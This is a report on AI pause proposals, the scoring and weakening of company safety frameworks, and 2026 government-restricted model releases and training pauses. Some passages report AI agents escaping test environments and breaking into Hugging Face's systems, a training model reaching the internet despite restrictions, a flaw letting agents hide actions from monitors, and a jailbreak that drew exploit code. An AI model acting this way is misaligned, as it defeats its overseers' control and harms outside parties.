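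The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'* reports that some critics of the letter thought its signers exaggerated the danger, while others accepted the danger but opposed a pause. Susannah Shattuck of Credo AI, which sells AI-governance software, took the second position in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*. She argued that even a small chance of enormous harm was a reason to develop safety measures as fast as the technology, rather than to stop. Geoff Schaefer, who led responsible-AI work at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, did not think there was cause for alarm yet and wanted to keep pursuing valuable uses safely.

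Shattuck's proposal works only if safety research can keep up. The signers thought it was already falling behind, so they wanted extra time. But she had a point that stopping does not by itself produce safety measures, and no company had committed to the joint work the signers proposed for the six months.

Blue and Hogan criticized the letter as a continuation of the 2017 Asilomar conference, with the same industry control and focus on catastrophes in the distant future. The letter's opening does cite the Asilomar principles, but the criticism fits the request itself less well. The signers wanted outside audits, new regulators and, if necessary, a government moratorium, all measures the industry had little reason to want.

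Supporters defended the letter mainly for its effect on public opinion. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the organizers credited it with starting a global conversation about AI risk. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, gave it "some credit" for the hearings governments were holding. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organizers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI.

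The letter probably contributed, but its influence is hard to separate from that of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which millions of people were trying for themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had left out any remedy to avoid disagreement over specific proposals, so company leaders could endorse the warning without being asked to stop.

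### Promises to stop later

On September 19, 2023, three days before the six months ran out, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

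A conditional pledge commits a company to stop only when it finds a specific danger it cannot contain, which addresses one objection to the letter. But the company still decides whether a model has reached that level of danger.

The commitments companies made to the White House that year were weaker still. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), they promised measures such as testing for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and publishing reports on their models' limits, but did not promise to stop anything. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any already released.

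The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a promise to stop, tied to thresholds that each company would set. But by late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If a company has not published its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell when it ought to stop.

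### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept their White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave a point only if a company's own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The study used evidence through the end of 2024.

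The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple, which had signed a year late, scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure in the abstract.)

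A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reason to keep its security details secret. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no such models, which made the commitment easy to meet. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also promotes the models. Wang and colleagues could not establish how much companies had changed because they signed, and recommended that future commitments require companies to report such changes.

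Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed companies' written promises rather than their conduct. They scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The benchmark is demanding for such a young field, but a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored 54 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discussed pausing, and it was often unclear who could make the final decision. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider a pause.

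The frameworks also change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through 43 versions of the frameworks from twelve developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of all changes, including additions, and gave no hint of 30 percent. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a specific figure, a doubling, from its threshold for AI-driven research progress.

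Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, although the documents included Anthropic's own policies. No second person coded the documents independently. When other Claude models recoded a sample, the totals changed by a few percentage points but the pattern remained. The exact percentages are uncertain, but companies have clearly loosened their frameworks more often than they have tightened them.

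*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several forms of AI governance on six dimensions and rates AI companies' voluntary commitments "failing" on four and "strained" on two. One reason it gives is that companies revise the commitments on their own and do not have to justify their safety decisions to any outside body. Such ratings depend on what the graders value. When a July 2026 assessment found companies retreating from their pledges, the French developer Mistral objected that the assessment's approach penalized companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own controls (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

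### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

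The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for models able to do something like compress two years of AI progress into one.

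| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | Yes, until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
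| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No |

The last case matters most, because a careless competitor puts the most commercial pressure on a company to keep going. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while such a competitor continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

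Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The US government had become more interested in competition than in safety rules. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the protections needed for later models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible."

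Anthropic said it could have kept its promise on paper by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest. However, Zhu counted 86 significant changes in the revision, and readers could not clearly identify 58 of them from Anthropic's account. Anthropic had published marked-up copies of most other revisions, but not of this one. One of the commitments it dropped without mention was to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

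Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model above the two-years-in-one threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Outsiders may learn more about the risks from these measures than they did from the earlier policy, but the measures do not oblige the company to stop.

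If Anthropic's own account is right, the old promise pushed staff to build the filters against chemical and biological weapons that the company introduced in May 2025. Anthropic never announced a training pause under the policy, so nobody learned whether it would have kept the promise if that had required a serious sacrifice.

Companies also had a new legal reason to be careful about what they promised. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic did not give the law as a reason for the change, and addresses its requirements in a separate document.

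### The criticism

The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, that Anthropic's reasoning could be self-reinforcing. If one company loosens its commitments because others are moving fast, it moves faster too and gives the others a reason to loosen theirs. This objection is strong against a leading developer because competitors can point to Anthropic just as Anthropic points to them. But it does not show that a lone pause would have slowed anyone else. In 1939, French physicists published their fission research even though physicists at Columbia had held back their own papers.

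In September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily, with a legal waiver from the US government, until regulation was in place (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). This was consistent with the February policy, under which Anthropic would accept limits if its competitors did too, and it left the company free to continue if they refused.

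On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released the "MisAnthropic Statement." Its signers said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as it warned that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. At least 80 prominent people had signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the total later passed 1,000. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The stock offering raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

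The complaint about weaker pledges rests largely on the February revision, and the documents support the signers on that point. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the organizers accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. The verdict that Anthropic is "not safe" is much broader. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian news report, observed that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic has cultivated a responsible image more carefully, and advanced self-improving AI more aggressively, than any other developer. Stelling and colleagues had rated Anthropic's safety framework the best of the twelve, but they scored the version that still contained the promise to pause.

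The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. This mix makes the statement harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for a pause. Verdon, for example, could object to Anthropic's lobbying or public image without wanting anyone to stop training.

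## Frontier models held back in 2026 by choice, by request and by order

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training unilaterally, but in April it chose to hold back a finished model. In June the US government ordered the company to cut off access to two newer models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The companies were freer to decide otherwise in some of these cases than in others, though all of them looked alike to the public because a powerful model existed and most people could not use it.

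### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Claude Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. The April version reportedly found weaknesses that human researchers had missed for decades, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release, according to Mondaq. The company shared it only with selected partners, to keep it from people who would misuse it (Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*). Anthropic calls this restricted release Project Glasswing, and the partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

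Holding the model back also drew attention to how dangerous it was. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos." Sacks granted that the warning had some truth, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the think tank Center for American Progress, traces the government's later interventions to that announcement.

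On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. The public had waited about two months for a model of this kind. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it used some of that time to make the model safer, moving staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on safeguards.

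### A voluntary framework, then an order

On June 2, a week before that launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models," a category that the director of the NSA would define using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could ask whether a model in development was covered. They could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, states that nothing in the section on the framework authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model.

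Under the order, the 30 days come before the limited release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. A draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

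On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its Mythos and Fable models. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license for foreign access "until further notice," according to News Times (2026). He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). PYMNTS covered the letter under the headline *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

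The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order.

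Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying that it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to. His account is hard to check because the government has not published the assessment. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined both the earlier and later versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, although they may have reached that view only after June 12.

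### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it was the version with more safeguards. Officials could vet a short list of organizations, whereas Fable had hundreds of millions of customers.

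Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned worldwide, 19 days after the shutdown.

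Lutnick attached conditions, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. The Atlantic Council describes them as proactively detecting security risks, coordinating with the government on future models and reporting malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organizations, a restriction that National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found was still in place in the second half of July.

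Anthropic limited Mythos by its own choice in April, under a legal order in June and under a private agreement in July. The agreement was stricter than Anthropic's original policy because it excluded the partners abroad that Glasswing had included, and the company was still negotiating to get them back in. Public access to Mythos stayed the same throughout, so someone who checked only that would have missed these changes.

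### The request to OpenAI

The request about GPT-5.6 came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

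OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on June 26, the same day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return. About 20 customers got access, but OpenAI did not name them. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that they used the model through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman had been blunter with his staff about the customer-by-customer approvals, so anyone who read only the public announcement would have underestimated the government's role.

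OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. The company wrote that it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote in a post quoted by TechCentral, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the surest way to get to a broad release within weeks.

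On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release of GPT-5.6, and the next day OpenAI began releasing the model to the general public (Quartz (2026)). OpenAI had kept to the preview until it had that approval, so as far as outsiders can tell it complied in full.

The effect of the restraint is unusually easy to estimate here. Altman wrote on June 26 that the preview was replacing an open launch planned for that day, which implies a 13-day delay. He had an incentive to blame the government for any delay, and OpenAI's announcement also cited the model's uncertain risks as a reason for releasing it in phases. But if OpenAI had still had weeks of its own work to do, it probably would not have been ready to launch the day after approval.

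### Could OpenAI have refused?

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A senior White House official told Politico that the order to Anthropic was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Axios reported the administration's complaint that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic's account may differ, but OpenAI's lesson came from the government's version, in which Anthropic resisted a request and lost its best products the same evening.

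When asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. His answer shows that a senior official regarded the order to Anthropic as leverage over other companies. However, he gave it after GPT-5.6 was already on sale, so it does not establish what anyone told OpenAI in June.

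There is some evidence that OpenAI would have cooperated anyway. On June 5, a week before Lutnick's letter, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI would follow the executive order. The company had therefore accepted government reviews before it had Anthropic's example to fear, though it had not accepted government approval of each customer. Under the executive order, developers and officials were supposed to choose early partners together, which was the part Altman disliked. OpenAI probably would have let the government test GPT-5.6 without any threat, but there is much less reason to think it would have let officials decide who could buy it.

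OpenAI's public objections are ambiguous evidence. A badly frightened company might have kept quiet, but complaining about a request is much less risky than refusing it.

The legal basis for any threat was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It also questions whether letting someone prompt a model amounts to exporting it, since the user never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown adds that the export-control bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis of its finding. On June 23 a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada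 sued to overturn the directive.

OpenAI might therefore have won in court if it had refused the request and received a similar order. But a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 13 days it lost by agreeing, and customers would have gone without the model in the meantime. An order that takes effect within hours can be an effective threat even if its legality is doubtful. By late June, a company had good reason to expect that the government would treat a refusal as grounds for such an order.

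### The framework nobody can read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not publish it. An official told Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules." Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

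People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Axios did not specify whether this meant the companies' employees or the government's. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

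Excluding open models leaves a large gap. In mid-June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. US government evaluators later judged it comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A review of American companies' closed models can delay the most capable systems, but it cannot stop anyone from downloading a slightly weaker one. Participation is also voluntary, at least formally, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

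Little is known about the reviews. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but that was before the framework existed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) observed in mid-October that the public still did not know who had seen the framework, which models it covers or whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

### Licensing by another name

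Many critics concluded that the United States had acquired a licensing system without passing a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed its writer's prediction of this outcome, made when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, where Conner is a vice president, agrees. It says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when everyone else may have it. Semafor calls the reviews "nominally voluntary."

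The Center for American Progress is most worried about favoritism. Before an election, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, without having to disclose it. The center cites the administration's record with Anthropic, which the Pentagon labeled a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of the company's models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law, process or oversight.

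The administration describes the same events as cooperation. Officials told reporters in June that they were working with the companies on shared approaches to a fast-growing technology, and the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Before the order to Anthropic, Just Security argued that this disclaimer conceded nothing, because a president could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but also told Congress that more regulation did not mean more national security.

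The critics are right that GPT-5.6 was in effect licensed. OpenAI had a product it wanted to sell, waited for officials to approve it and released it the next day. It is less certain that later models were licensed too, because the government may have tested them without holding a veto. Fortune's sources said the companies had agreed to the framework, but a company can agree to a review without promising to wait for permission.

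### Limited first releases in September

On September 3 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and released it first to customers of its Daybreak security platform. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "at this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority" (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). Subscribers to the most expensive plans complained online that they could not use it (NewsBricks, *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived*). OpenAI began extending access to Business and Pro customers a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*).

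One day is too short for defenders to fix much. OpenAI imposed a more substantial restriction by limiting Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted security defenders. Users of the free service and the cheapest paid plan got no access to Astra, but the cost of running the model may have been as much a reason for that as safety.

Later that month, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 was likely to be late. The next day, an Android Authority article listed one version, GPT-6.1 Sol, among that week's new models. Either the delay was very short or it affected a different version.

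Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and at first offered it only to a very limited group focused on cybersecurity defense (Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, said the limited release gave Google more confidence and got the model to defenders as soon as possible, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google's security program, Fairwind, has more than 650 partners, but only some of them received Argon. Those partners had to control which employees used it and log their use, and they could not share or resell access, as Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* reports. Google added the model to the Gemini app and Google Search on October 13 (Moon (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*). Users had waited 13 days, the same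 wait as for GPT-5.6.

Google presented the limited start as its own decision, but it also said it was taking part in the government's voluntary review. The partners it favored, including governments and operators of critical infrastructure, are the kind that Trump's order was meant to help. Google may have wanted exactly what officials wanted, or officials may have asked for it. The framework's secrecy prevents outsiders from ruling out either possibility. By the autumn, it was less certain that a model was being held back by choice than it had been with Mythos in April.

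### What outsiders could confirm

Anyone with an account can check whether a company offers a model to the public, but it is much harder to check who has access during a limited release or what the company's own employees are doing with the model.

| Model and period | Route | What outsiders could confirm | What rested on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, from April | Choice | The public could not use it; some partners were known | The full list of users, and how much Anthropic used it internally |
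| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1 | Order | Fable 5 stopped working for everyone, then returned | That Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too; who used Mythos 5 after June 26 |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | Request | The public could not use it until July 9 | That only about 20 customers had it, and who they were |
| GPT-6 Astra, from September 3 | Choice | Most subscribers had to wait; ordinary accounts lacked the strongest hacking functions | Which defenders received those functions |
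| Gemini 4 Argon, September 30 to October 13 | Choice, alongside a government review | The public could not use it at first | Which partners had it, and whether they followed Google's rules |

The shutdown of Fable 5 was the easiest to confirm, because a secret exception for ordinary customers would have been almost impossible to hide among so many users. Complaints from a smaller group, Astra's would-be customers, helped confirm that Astra was also being withheld. The complaints were credible because these people were paying for the best model, could not get it, and had no reason to help OpenAI look cautious.

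The government could see more than the public because it knew which customers had GPT-5.6 and which organizations had Mythos 5, and could compare the companies' records with its own lists. The lists did not show whether an approved customer had passed its access on to someone else. Internal use also continued. By the time Google announced Argon, thousands of its employees were already working with the model, and some had used it to free up memory across the company's data centers. Google volunteered this information to promote the product, but a company that wanted to keep its internal use quiet would not have had to disclose it.

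Outsiders could check some of the conditions for Fable's return. Anthropic invited security researchers to look for and report new jailbreaks, which let them test the improved safeguards. But outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was reporting malicious activity to the government or coordinating with it on future models. Those promises were in a private letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

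## Training pauses and delays that AI companies announced in 2026

Pausing training hurts a developer more than limiting a release, because its own researchers also have to wait for the next model. OpenAI announced several training pauses in August and September 2026, and Anthropic announced a delay in November.

### What stopped and what continued

Two events led to OpenAI's summer pauses. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In early August, OpenAI found evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The September pause came after a model in training reached the live internet despite restrictions. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay.

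| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer halt | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Other work; OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining | Two weeks; OpenAI gave no dates | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until August 28; no start date given | New safety and security requirements in place |
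| OpenAI's Astra restriction | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra work that met them | From August 7; different for each job | Each job had to meet the controls |
| OpenAI's September stop | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on weaker models; possibly pretraining | September 20 to October 1 | A confirmed repair and further security tests |
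| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Work on existing models and training methods | November to at least January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own safety progress |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Safety, security and alignment research | 14 days for each such model | None beyond the 14 days |

The August 7 restriction halted OpenAI's work on Astra only where it lacked the new protections, such as isolated test environments and limits on the model's network access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. On August 18, OpenAI said that a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems and that safety and alignment work would move first, so research on making the model more capable probably waited longest.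 Apparently, no government had asked OpenAI to slow down. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt in the same August 18 post, after it had ended. The largest run was still on hold that day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted ten days later. Two days after that report, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The paused run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay the version that customers received in September. The two-week halt may have delayed that version, because it stopped some of Astra's own training.

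Some measures continued to make research slower and more expensive after the halts ended, though nobody would count them as a pause. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it monitored. Staff were supposed to pause that activity if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

### The eleven days in September

OpenAI says its September pause lasted eleven days, but much of the work may have stopped for only about half that time. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes an incident report in which the company wrote that it first stopped the affected training run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Condon reported that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after disclosing other incidents on Friday, September 25. If the wider pause began then, it lasted less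 than a week.

The scope of OpenAI's pause is also uncertain. The company paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The words "with tool-use" could apply only to inference (running a trained model) or to the whole list. If they apply to the whole list, the pause did not cover pretraining, which does not involve tools. When work restarted, OpenAI mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Pretraining may therefore have continued throughout.

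OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had reached the internet, even though the scoring system had correctly penalized the behavior. Outsiders do not know how much work the company abandoned.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then fixed. Training resumed on October 1, but the public did not hear about it until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until then, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was still on.

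METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had meanwhile found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than usual because the company was short of computing power. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity. Chips that are not training a model can serve waiting customers instead. There is no evidence that this was the motive, and the internet incident was reason enough to stop.

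### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In August, when OpenAI announced its first halt, Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. By late October, it had decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock offering and said it had made the decision "recently". Amodei announced the delay to the wider public on November 30.

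Mathur reported that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects during the delay. The company has set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has not published a list of tasks it must finish before training starts. Amodei said only that the company would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

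The critic at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. That is a fair objection to the dates, but the prospectus makes it more likely that Anthropic did postpone something, since, as the critic concedes, a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties.

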